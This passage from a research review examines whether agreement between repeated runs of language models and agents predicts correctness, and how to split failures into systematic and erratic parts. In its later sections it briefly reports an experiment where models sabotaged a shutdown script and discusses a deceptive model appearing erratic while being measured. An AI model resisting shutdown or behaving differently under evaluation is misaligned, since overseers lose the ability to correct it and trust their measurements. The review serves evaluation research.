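Judged equivalence ranks first among the fixed scores, but the margins are small and the individual results are very uncertain. Eight of the 20 combinations had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and their 95% intervals typically extended 0.17 either way, compared with about 0.10 for the other twelve. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the gap was clearly larger than chance only for Qwen3.5-9B.

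Bouchard and Chauhan also counted the agent's turns in the single reference run and predicted success when there were few. Over the 15 combinations from τ²-bench, this count had an average AUROC of about 0.66, close to the 0.68 for judged equivalence, which needed three more runs of every task. Long conversations with a customer often mean that something has gone wrong, and low agreement between runs may partly reflect the same problems. More runs would probably widen the gap a little, since judged equivalence rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three.

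Self-assessment did much worse in Mehta's experiment. Three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, and the ratings had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55, while consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74 on the same questions. Bouchard and Chauhan showed the model its full record, the company's rules and the list of tools, which may be why their version worked better, but it wasn't dependable either. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, the probability of "true" scored 0.36, worse than guessing, while judged equivalence scored 0.87.

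### When failed runs match

To see why agreement sometimes misleads, Bouchard and Chauhan grouped pairs of runs from τ²-bench by whether each run succeeded. For each group, the table gives the share of pairs the judge rated equivalent and the average edit similarity between the two runs' action sequences.

| Pair of runs | Number of pairs | Judged equivalent | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
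| One succeeded | 1,029 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Both failed | 1,918 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Pairs of failed runs matched far less often than pairs of successful runs, which is why agreement is usually a good sign of success. But they matched nearly twice as often as pairs with one success and one failure. Some of the 0.40 match rate for failed pairs comes from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly accepted non-equivalent pairs at a rate of 0.22 here too, about a quarter of the failed pairs were truly equivalent.

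These rates can replace the simple assumptions made at the start. If they hold for every task and runs are independent, a task that the agent solves with probability p should have an average judged agreement of

0.95p² + 0.22 × 2p(1 − p) + 0.40(1 − p)²

Agreement between runs is 0.40 when the agent never solves the task, 0.36 when it solves it 20% of the time, and 0.40 again at 40%. It then climbs to 0.69 at 80% and 0.95 at 100%. On this curve, high agreement is good evidence of success, but a score around 0.40 could come from an agent that solves the task 40% of the time or from one that never solves it.

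Comparing tasks shows the same thing. Bouchard and Chauhan had four runs of each task. Judged agreement averaged 0.96 on tasks the agent solved every time, and 0.40 both on tasks it solved sometimes and on tasks it never solved. The score distinguishes the tasks the agent solved every time from the rest, but on average it doesn't distinguish those it sometimes solved from those it never did.

For weak agents, agreement between runs can signal failure rather than success. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of the telephone-company tasks, and judged equivalence had an AUROC of 0.342 there, so successful runs tended to agree less with other runs than failed ones did. The pair rates predict such a reversal. If the other runs succeed 11% of the time, a successful run should match 30% of them and a failed run 38%. The AUROC is based on only 12 successes, so chance may have exaggerated the reversal.

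A low success rate doesn't always reverse the signal. Qwen2.5-7B also solved 11% of those tasks, but the overlap of its action sets had an AUROC of 0.72, and setting aside the tasks with the lowest judged agreement still improved its success rate. Perhaps its few successes fell on tasks it could solve repeatedly. The signal did reverse for the same model on the airline tasks, where the overlap of its action sets had an AUROC of 0.22. It solved only one of those 50 tasks in all four runs, and it never solved 31 of them.

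Self-assessment worked well where judged equivalence failed. On the telephone-company tasks, the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to "true" had an AUROC of 0.85 (interval 0.73 to 0.95). An agent may repeat a failure in every run and still recognize it when it rereads its work.

### Five patches and none that works

Coding agents give the clearest examples of repeated failure. In Mehta's study, four models each attempted 50 bug fixes five times. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. Llama 4 submitted on 99% of runs and passed on 18%. Gemini submitted on only 70% of runs and passed on 50%. Ranking the models by submission rate alone would put Gemini last, although only Claude fixed more bugs.

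Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure if the agent submits a patch on all five runs and none passes. The failure is silent because nothing crashes and every run looks finished. The table shows how many of the 50 tasks met this definition and how similar the five patches were.

| Model | Silent failures | Share of all failing runs | Patch similarity, silent failures | Patch similarity, all tasks |
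|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 68% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 16% | 0.39 | 0.42 |

In one of Claude's silent failures, a Python library converted a certain kind of data without warning the user, and the fix was to delete the four lines that did the conversion. Claude thought the task was to add a warning and keep the conversion. It spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each run and submitted five patches that failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

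Mehta argues that most silent failures are like this, with the agent rebuilding the same wrong fix each time, and cites as evidence that patches for unrelated tasks had a similarity of only 0.01. This baseline is weak because patches for different bugs usually edit different files, and any two attempts at one bug would share more text. A fairer comparison is with patches for tasks the agent sometimes or always solved. If the last two columns use the same measure, as seems likely, GPT-5's average on its other 31 tasks was about 0.30, slightly above the 0.27 for its silent failures.

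So the wrong patches were about as alike as the right ones, and a reviewer could not have used patch similarity to tell which bugs GPT-5 had fixed. The comparison doesn't show that a shared misreading caused every silent failure, since five different wrong fixes would also count as one.

The failures also overlapped between models. Of GPT-5's 19 silent failures, about 17 were also silent failures for Llama 4, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if the two sets were unrelated. There were eight tasks that no model solved on any run. Mehta asked agents to explain their reading of the bug before editing, but GPT-5's success rate rose only from 44% to 46% and Claude's stayed at 65%.

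Unexpectedly, silent failures in the coding tasks were somewhat more common where runs were short, whereas short conversations in the customer-service tasks tended to succeed. Part of the coding result probably reflects differences between models, since GPT-5 and Llama 4 had both the shortest runs and the most silent failures. A warning sign tested on one kind of task may indicate the opposite on another.

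### Do repeated errors shrink as models improve?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that models repeat across runs on factual questions. They call an error self-consistent if a model's temperature-zero answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the first. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

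Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error. The sampled answers all share a meaning, so their entropy is close to the minimum and no correct answer can score much lower. The number of self-consistent errors is the finding that matters.

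Models can improve through reasoning as well as size. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without a chain of thought. Each model's weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. The models answered each problem from five benchmarks eight times per mode. Althoubi then calculated the agreement rate among the wrong answers, which is c in the formula at the start.

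Reasoning raised c in all ten comparisons, from an average of 0.37 to 0.53. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, one comparison had too few problems to include, and reasoning raised c in the other nine. Across all ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. These figures suggest that reasoning reduced the total number of repeated errors, perhaps by half, while making repeats a larger share of the remaining errors.

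The agents in Mehta's HotpotQA experiment fit this pattern. Claude was the most accurate of the four models, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it used only one or two action sequences across runs, compared with 25% of Llama's errors. As a model improves, it makes fewer errors, but agreement between its runs can become a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar problem in a much larger set of answers. In a graduate course, 53 students each ran GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question on hard science and mathematics questions, producing 265,000 answers in total. The share of runs giving the most common answer had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.59 with whether that answer was right. On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model was more consistent between runs than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but no more accurate.

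Some of that agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose the last option too rarely, whatever it contained. A model giving free-form advice could have a similar habit, such as recommending the cautious course whatever the baker's accounts show, and ten runs would then agree for a reason unrelated to the shop.

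Collecting more runs does not correct the error when a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such fixed tendencies account for agreement on wrong answers. They estimated each tendency from some of the runs, simulated the other runs as independent draws, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement.

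For five open-weight models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement, as it should if repeated runs of one prompt are independent. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59 to 78% on the mathematics. The GPT-4.1 runs came from Ding's students, who wrote their own prompts, so the preferred answer may have changed with the prompt. Allowing preferences to vary between sets of runs was more than enough to account for the remaining agreement.

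A second model can catch some repeated errors, often because it knows the right answer. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. But when both models fail, their agreement can be falsely reassuring. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models chose the same wrong option on 50 to 71% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question had only three wrong options, so some of these matches would be expected by chance. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong.

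### How much agreement should change a user's confidence

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and company accounts. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and scored how consistent the answers were. This score mixes inconsistency between runs with sensitivity to wording, so the results may be different if the requests were identical.

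Answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 were much less likely to be wrong than the rest, with an error rate of 5.8% compared with 33.7%. They still accounted for 60% of wrong answers, which is the headline finding, because they made up 90% of all answers.

In the same counts, disagreement between runs is stronger evidence of failure than agreement is of success. About 93% of correct answers were consistent, but so were 60% of wrong ones, so consistency multiplies the odds of being correct by only 1.5, while inconsistency divides them by about five. If these rates held for a model that was right half the time, agreement would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 61%, and disagreement would lower it to 16%.

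The next table compares error rates with and without agreement. For the HotpotQA agents, agreement means that three runs gave the same answer. For the science questions, it means that at least 80% of runs did.

| Model and task | Wrong overall | Wrong when runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 19% | 12% |
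| Gemini 3 Pro, HotpotQA | 28% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, science | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 9% | 6% |

The error rate was lower in every row when runs agreed, but sometimes only barely. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 come from only 48 questions, and Ding notes that a few of the science questions may have wrong answer keys. Even so, the two GPT-4.1 figures are hard to dismiss. Its runs agreed on 77% of the questions, and almost half of those answers were wrong.

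The last column depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.5 were right on 94% of the finance answers they gave consistently, mainly because they were right on 91% of all answers. Agreement looks most reliable for models that need little checking because they are usually right anyway.

In Mehta's experiment, agreement between Gemini's final answers was nearly useless for predicting its errors, but the number of different action sequences predicted errors better for Gemini than for any other model. Gemini's runs seem to have reached the same wrong answers through different actions.

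### What carries over to open-ended tasks

The evidence that disagreement is a warning is stronger than the evidence that agreement signals success, but it applies less well when no correct answer exists. On a question with one right answer, disagreement proves that some runs are wrong. If ten runs split six, three and one, at most six can be right. The baker's replies split the same way, but signing and closing may both be defensible, so the split doesn't prove that any reply is wrong.

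Disagreement is still a warning sign when two outputs can't both be acceptable. If one reply reports that last year's accounts show a loss of £4,000 and another reports a profit of £2,000, at least one is wrong. The same applies when the airline agent grants a refund on some runs and refuses it on others. A researcher studying open-ended replies could therefore extract the facts and calculations behind each recommendation and measure agreement on them separately. Disagreement about the facts or calculations would suggest an error, while disagreement about the recommendation alone might only mean that the decision is close.

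Agreement between runs is just as weak a sign of success here. All ten replies could recommend signing because the accounts support it, or because every run counted a one-off insurance payment as ordinary sales. The owner would see the same ten recommendations either way, just as GPT-5's reviewer would have seen similar patches whether or not GPT-5 had fixed the bug.

The value of agreement depends on how often a model does acceptable work, which is also harder to know on open-ended tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field. Without an answer key, experts would have to judge whether each reply is acceptable. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen replies to requests on which the runs agreed, and find six unacceptable. The true rate is probably between 2% and 13%. They should also check a sample of replies to requests on which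 the runs disagreed, because agreement is worth measuring as a sign of quality only if the failure rate is clearly lower where the runs agree.

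## Can systematic failure be separated from erratic failure?

Experts who count the unacceptable replies in a sample learn how often the model fails, but not whether it would fail the same way again. A systematic failure recurs in much the same form in nearly every run. An erratic failure appears in only some runs, or differs each time. An engineer can often work around an erratic failure by running the request again or taking a vote over several runs, but neither helps if every run fails in the same way.

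Statisticians separate systematic from erratic failure by splitting error into bias and variance. This requires a target to measure error against, which open-ended tasks lack.

### One set of runs, four possible splits

Let f be the output of one run, f̄ the average output over all runs, and y the target. With squared error,

E‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

or error = bias² + variance. Bias² measures how far the average output is from the target, and variance is the spread of the runs around their own average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

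error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if every run makes the same error and 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

For answers that aren't numbers, each possible answer gets its own axis. Signing the lease (A) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), closing the shop (B) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), a single extra year (C) becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), and the last place is for an answer that no run gave. The baker's ten runs average (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). Their variance is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, whatever the target is. (The correction for having only ten runs would raise it to 0.60, as before.) The bias does depend on the target:

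| Right answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sign) | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| B (close) | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| C (one year) | 1.26 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| None of these | 1.46 | 0.54 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

About two thirds of the error comes from variation between runs if A is right, but only about a quarter does if no run gave the right answer. More runs would give better estimates of the three shares, but they wouldn't rule out any of the four rows.

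Full agreement does settle one thing. If all ten runs recommend signing, the variance is zero, so any error must be systematic.

### What the ratio adds to accuracy

Many evaluations record only whether a run passed. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, let the target be 1, and let p be the chance of passing. Then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

On a single pass-or-fail task, dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.90, and one that never passes scores 0, even if it fails in a different way each time.

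The ratio becomes more informative over many tasks, where it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors:

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

The ratio is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would pass if the same task were run again. Rabanser and colleagues' two agents both have an average success rate of 60%, but the ratio is 0 for the agent that always fails the same tasks and 0.60 for the agent with a 60% chance of passing each task.

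If the evaluation also records which wrong answer each run gave, the ratio for one task depends on c, the chance that two failed runs match:

error-incoherence = [1 + p − c(1 − p)] / 2

If a model is right with probability p, the ratio lies between p, when all its failures are identical, and (1 + p)/2, when no two match. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the range is 0.90 to 0.95, so the ratio gives almost no information about whether its failures resemble each other. A model that is never right can't score above 0.50, however erratic it is.

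### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues applied the decomposition to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), all from 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 bug fixes from SWE-bench, and questions on topics such as being shut down, with one option labeled as the safe answer.

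They ran each question at least 30 times. With o3-mini, averages over all the science questions were stable at about 30 runs, but the team warns that figures for single questions may not be. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 21% chance of failing all 30 runs, which would make its failure look systematic.

Each science and general-knowledge question was run three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in its prompt. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from differences between the prompts.

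For the bug fixes, the team recorded which of the project's tests each patch passed. Each test either passes or fails, so error-incoherence here is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass on another run. Thirty different wrong patches that fail the same tests count as purely systematic error. The measure can't show whether the agent misread the bug the same way each time, which was also unclear for Mehta's silent failures.

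The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, for agents, the number of actions. This held for every model and type of task. It seems to be because failures after brief reasoning tend to be on questions the model nearly always gets wrong, while more of the failures after long reasoning are on questions it sometimes gets right. Lower accuracy on harder questions doesn't by itself explain the rise, because a lower success rate on a pass-or-fail task means lower error-incoherence.

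Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern within single questions when they split each question's runs at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with little difference in accuracy.

On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family behaved similarly, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

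Averaging several runs lowered the ratio of variance to total error. The team asked o4-mini each science question 320 times, had it give a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities in batches of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to batch size and bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. If A is the baker's right answer, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.54 to 0.054 and the ratio from 0.675 to 0.17. If B is right, the error would fall only from 1.40 to 0.91, because most of it is bias.

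The baker can't average a five-year lease with closing the shop, so the baker would have to take a vote across runs instead. With enough runs in each vote, A would win nearly every time. Voting removes the error if A is right, but if A is wrong, it raises the failure rate from 60% of single runs to almost 100% of votes.

### Why the open-ended questions have no ratio

The team also asked the safety questions without the answer options, so the models replied in their own words. They could not calculate error-incoherence for these replies because there was no target vector to measure bias from. They reported only the variance of the replies' embeddings, which rose with reasoning length on most sets of questions.

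They chose not to use language models as judges because they wanted measures that were well defined, unbiased and comparable between models. If a judge penalized a harmless habit in every run, the penalty would count as bias, and if it scored identical replies differently, the difference would count as variance.

Embeddings remove the need for a judge but don't solve the larger problem, because their variance corresponds only to the baker's 0.54. Replies varied more after longer reasoning, but the result doesn't show that they were worse or how much of any failure was systematic.

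### Objections and replies

The paper's wider question is whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), an essay by the LessWrong forum user RobertM, argues that the measurements can't support that conclusion.

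One objection is that error-incoherence can be high when there is almost no error. If variance contributes 0.001 and bias a thousandth of that, error-incoherence is 0.999, though the model is nearly perfect. Another objection is that a broken model that always gives the same output scores 0 and so counts as perfectly coherent. In a reply, one of the paper's authors accepted the second objection but argued that a high score is still a good sign in the first case, because any unwanted behavior would vary from run to run.

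The broken model fails the same way every time, so its ratio of 0 correctly identifies the failure as systematic rather than erratic. But the ratio doesn't measure quality, and a study should report the total error next to it so that readers don't mistake a low ratio for good performance.

The word "incoherence" encourages misreadings because it ordinarily suggests confused thinking, while the ratio describes only how a model's errors are distributed over runs. In the discussion below RobertM's essay, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript are related. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to refer to "error incoherence", and the current paper uses "error-incoherence",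 though the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has "incoherence".

RobertM also objects to the paper's emphasis on larger models being less coherent, since the ratio fell or stayed level with size in most comparisons. The author replied that two of the three settings show a clear rise with intelligence, and only the experiments on existing language models gave mixed results. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

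Neither of those two settings involves repeated runs of a language model on one request. One is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behavior fits a single set of goals. The other is an experiment that trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. But these networks ran without random sampling, so the variance came from different starting points. RobertM adds that the small networks' bias reflected a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. The decomposition can't distinguish the two, because an agent that can't find the right answer and one that aims at a different answer may produce the same outputs.

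The formula can also make a better model look less coherent. Suppose a small model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and one particular wrong answer in the rest, while a larger model gives the right answer in 60% and the same wrong answer in the rest. Both have an agreement rate of 0.52, so they are equally consistent, but error-incoherence is 0.40 for the small model and 0.60 for the larger one.

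The paper's main version of the measure has a stronger form of this effect. It replaces squared error with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right answer. When a model names a single option, the others have a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the team replaces each zero with about 10⁻¹². The ratio is then very nearly

(1 − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the right answer)

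It equals 1 whenever the most common answer is right, whether that answer appears in 40% of runs or 99%. For the baker, it would be 1.00 if A is right, 0.57 if B is, 0.44 if C is and 0.40 if none of them is. The Qwen3 models answered in this way, while the main results for Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models used stated probabilities. Hägele and colleagues report that squared error gives qualitatively similar trends, but squared error has a milder version of the same problem.

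Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* after reanalyzing the raw data. They found that nearly all the error counts as variance when the most common answer is right, and that four other measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest. On the hardest questions, where the larger Qwen3 models improved fastest, the ratio may therefore rise more because answers get better than because they become less stable.

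The link with reasoning length has other explanations too. Uncertainty may make a model both reason for longer and change its answer between runs, without the length causing the change. Comparing long and short runs of the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for uncertainty, because a model may be less sure in some runs than in others. The link may also come from the questions rather than the models, since questions may differ in how many options a long argument can make plausible. In the experiment that changed length directly, by contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

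The dispute about AI risk depends partly on which situations the tests include. In reply, the author treats a deceptive model as a clear case of bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM answers that such a model could look friendly and somewhat erratic as long as anyone was measuring it. The decomposition classifies consistent bad behavior correctly if it occurs during the test. Otherwise, the behavior adds nothing to the measured bias, and the ratio describes only the model's ordinary mistakes.

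A commenter on the essay pointed out that the decomposition also counts useful variation as error, such as when a game player's best strategy is to be unpredictable.

### Newer models, measured differently

Later work on newer models has mostly used other measures. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They argue that a coherent model's answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which models sometimes sabotaged a script that would shut them down. The sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

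To limit both causes, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. In one, someone who has had four beers asks for confirmation that it is fine to drive home. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the 20 replies by position, treating two positions as different if no single speaker could sincerely hold both. The entropy across positions averaged 0.06 nats, equivalent to about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

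This doesn't contradict the results on reasoning length. Graham and colleagues measured how much models contradict themselves, while error-incoherence is a share of the remaining error, so a model can contradict itself very little and still have high error-incoherence. They also acknowledge that their questions resemble what companies train models to answer well. They would have left out the baker's question, where two recommendations may both be defensible.

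Their measure has no target either, so a model that told the driver to go ahead in all 20 replies would also have an entropy of zero.

The method revealed the most about models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One of these, trained to write insecure code, averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers usually rate such models by how often they give a harmful response, but a model with a stable harmful character can have the same rate as one that switches between characters. The insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on school math problems, so some of its inconsistency may reflect general damage from the training.

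### What a substitute for the answer key must get right

Separating systematic from erratic failure in open-ended work requires a substitute for the answer key. The main danger is that the substitute and the model share an error, which then counts as a success.

Suppose a model always fails 20 of 100 requests, passes another 20 half the time, and always passes the other 60. It fails an expected 30 requests per run, and its true error-incoherence is 5/30, or 0.17. If the substitute shares 15 of the 20 systematic errors, the expected number of visible failures falls to 15 and the ratio rises to 0.33. If it shares all 20, the ratio is 0.50. Errors that the substitute shares with the model hide systematic failures first, so the model looks both better and more erratic than it is.

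### Acceptable answers, rubrics and rules

The most direct substitute for a correct answer is a set of acceptable answers. If experts decide that signing and closing are both reasonable for the baker but a single extra year is not, nine of the ten runs pass. The error is 0.10, made up of 0.01 bias² and 0.09 variance, so error-incoherence is 0.90. If they accept only signing, the error is 0.40 and error-incoherence is 0.60. If they accept all three, the error is zero and error-incoherence is undefined.

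On a single request, this ratio equals the success rate, as any pass-or-fail score does, and it becomes useful only over many requests. It also assumes that the experts' list of acceptable answers is right. If the experts and the model both mistake a one-off insurance payment for ordinary sales, the experts will put "sign" on the list, and a systematic failure will pass every time. Experts should therefore write the list before they read the model's replies, and without using a language model to draft it, since that model might make the same mistake.

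Experts can't always list the acceptable answers in advance, but they may be able to say what a good reply contains. A rubric turns this into a score for each run, with full marks as the target. If s is the score between 0 and 1, the decomposition is

E(1 − s)² = (1 − average s)² + variance of s

Ten runs that all score 0.7 have an error of 0.09, all of it bias. If half the runs score 0.5 and half score 0.9, the average is still 0.7, but the error is 0.13 and error-incoherence is 0.31.

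A single total score can hide erratic failure. Suppose a rubric for the baker's notice to the landlord has three criteria: the right recipient, the right date and the right shop. Half the runs get only the recipient wrong, and the other half get only the date wrong. Every run scores two thirds, so the variance is zero and the failure looks systematic. Treating the criteria separately, as Hägele and colleagues did with unit tests, gives an error-incoherence of 0.50.

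Using a rubric instead of an answer key assumes that a reply with full marks is acceptable and that the scorer applies the criteria correctly. The researcher can estimate the scorer's random noise and subtract it from the variance, but can't do the same for its consistent mistakes. If the scorer has the same blind spot as the model, every faulty run gets full marks, and if it marks down a harmless phrase that the model always uses, the model wrongly appears to fail systematically.

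Rules require less agreement about what makes a reply good. Whatever the advice to the baker, its figures should match the accounts, its sums should be correct, and it should not propose any step for after the lease ends. A program or a person can often check such rules without judging the recommendation. A failure is systematic if all ten replies break the same rule and erratic if three do. Rules seem the most dependable of the substitutes because breaking one is itself evidence of failure.

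Obeying the rules is much weaker evidence of success. The ratio describes only the failures the rules cover, so the approach assumes that these include the ones that matter. A rule that figures must match the accounts would catch an invented loss but miss the insurance payment, because that money is in the accounts and whoever wrote the rule didn't think to exclude it.

### Other models as the reference

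When no expert is available, a researcher can use a second model's answer as the target. In the baker's table, error-incoherence is 0.675 if that answer is to sign and 0.39 if it is to close. The researcher has to assume that the second model is right, or at least that its errors are unrelated to the first model's.

Evidence from tasks with answer keys counts against that assumption. Ding found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong option, and Mehta's coding agents repeatedly failed many of the same tasks. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models made more closely related errors, even when different companies built them. This substitute may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

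Disagreement between models is more informative. If the answer is a profit in all ten runs of one model and a loss in all ten runs of another, at least one of the models is failing systematically. We couldn't learn this from either model's runs alone. Like disagreement between runs, disagreement between models shows failure on factual questions, but not when the answers are recommendations that may both be acceptable.

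### Changing the request

Repeating a request exactly can't expose an error caused by its wording. To look for such errors, a researcher can rewrite the request in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the result changes. This doesn't require an answer key, but it assumes that every version has the same acceptable answers.

Varying the wording also changes what counts as systematic. Suppose a model always recommends signing for six wordings of the baker's request, closing for three, and one more year for the tenth. The pooled variance is 0.54, the same as for the original ten runs, but the variance within each wording is zero. An owner who reuses one wording will always get the same advice, while a company that serves many owners will see unpredictable results. Researchers should run each wording several times and report the variance within wordings separately from the variance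 between them.

Comparing a model's answers across rewordings of a question won't reveal an error it makes every time. In Zhang and colleagues' finance test, 60% of wrong answers were consistent across the altered questions. Every version of the baker's request includes the same accounts, so a model that misreads the insurance payment in one version will probably misread it in all of them.

Changing the facts in a problem can also reveal systematic failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in templates for math problems and found that failures clustered on particular values. On one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35. These failures were predictable from the input, but someone who saw only the overall error rate might have called them erratic. Sampling each problem more times separated the repeated errors from the incidental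 ones.

That study had an answer key, but a researcher can adapt the idea to requests without one if it is clear which way a change to the request should shift the answer. Doubling the rent should never make a model more likely to recommend signing. Removing the insurance payment should make signing less attractive, and if it has no effect, the model may be ignoring the accounts. The test depends on the researcher's view of how the advice should change, and a researcher will find the insurance error this way only if they already suspect that the payment matters.

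### Rerunning from the decision

In long runs, an agent may instead fail because it reads an instruction early on and loses track of it after doing a lot of other work. One proposed test is to go back to the moment before the decision, repeat the instruction there, and let the agent continue. If the failure disappears, the agent was probably able to follow the instruction but had lost track of it.

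Lee similarly regards an agent that solves a task on some runs and fails it on others as capable but unreliable, and suggests constraining how it carries out the task instead of replacing the model. Agents in that study had only three attempts at each task. An agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all three 34% of the time, so some tasks that look beyond an agent's ability are ones it can sometimes do.

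The test needs comparison runs that restart from the same point without the reminder, because a fresh attempt may succeed anyway. Suppose four of ten continuations fail without the reminder and one of ten fails with it. If the reminder had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Repeating the instruction also assumes that the researcher knows which information the agent needed, which is already part of an answer key. If the baker's lease requires notice by registered post and neither the owner nor the researcher knows this, an agent reminded to notify the landlord will email promptly in all ten runs, but none of the emails will be valid notice. Even when a reminder works, it shows why the agent failed but not whether the failure is systematic or erratic, since an agent can lose track of the same instruction in every run.
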